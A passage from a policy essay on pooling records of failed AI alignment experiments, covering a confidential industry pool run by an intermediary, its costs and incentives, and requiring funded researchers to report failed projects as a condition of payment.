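The leading AI companies would be the main contributors to a closed pool, because each would want to see the others' records. A trusted intermediary would hold the records and hide whatever each owner considered sensitive, as Lhasa did for eTOX. A company could ask whether anyone had tried a certain method on a model of a certain size. The intermediary could send the company the record or pass further questions to the owner, as eTRANSAFE does. Since a question can reveal a company's plans, the intermediary would have to keep questions confidential too.

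Such a pool would be hard to start because, as Albert points out, companies will not join until it contains something valuable, and it will contain little until they join. The white paper suggests starting with small research institutes and uncontroversial topics and approaching the leading companies later. That could build trust, but it would not show that the leading companies would share their expensive failures.

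Albert also warns that a company might submit false research to mislead its rivals. The intermediary could rerun experiments on open models to catch this, but not experiments on a company's private model unless the company gave it access.

A more likely problem is that companies would contribute whatever they lost least by sharing. In C-Path's Alzheimer's database, this was mostly data on patients who took a placebo. In an alignment pool, it might be thousands of small experiments by AI agents on open models. Granting access according to the number of records a company submitted would encourage this. The intermediary could instead count only experiments above a certain cost, or ask members which records had changed their plans.

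The savings might not cover the running costs either. Suppose five companies each run 20 tests a year on large models at $50,000 each, and one test in ten repeats a failure that another member has recorded. The pool would save at most $500,000 a year. Albert wants five staff in the first year, who would cost $1 million at $200,000 each. The pool would break even if one test in five were a repeat, but nobody knows whether the true share is close to that. Companies might still join if they cared more about getting safer methods sooner than about saving money.

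Even a successful pool would leave out researchers outside the member companies, and start-ups could complain that it helped the largest companies stay ahead.

### A condition of funding

Organisations that pay for alignment research could require the universities, non-profits and small companies they fund to record every project that failed or stopped early, as a condition of payment. *The Missing Half of Science* (2026) proposes this for publicly funded research in general. To receive a milestone or final payment, researchers would deposit a short report in a shared database explaining what they tried, why they stopped and what others should know. They could keep sensitive details private for a time.

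Ellis (2025), in *Improving Research Transparency and Efficiency through Mandatory Publication of Study Results*, recommends that the White House's science office require every federal grant to produce a published output, so that failures are recorded too. The A4 trial in Alzheimer's research is a precedent, since its funder's policy required the researchers to share their final data.

A funder knows which projects it paid for, so unlike a voluntary registry, it can tell which reports are missing. It can also penalize missing reports by withholding money, which is quicker than waiting for a regulator to impose a fine, which may never happen.

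This would miss most of the alignment research that the leading companies fund with their own money, including their tests on production models. Grantees who hope for another grant may describe a failure as a partial success or write a few vague lines. Funders would need someone to read the reports and would have to be willing to withhold payment from people they want to support. They could also pay a small bonus for a good report, similar to the write-up grants Scher suggested.

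Reports could also come too late. A grant may last a year or more, and AI companies release new models every few months, so a report at the end could describe an experiment on a model that few people still use. Reporting at each milestone would get the results out sooner, but grantees would have to spend more time on reports.
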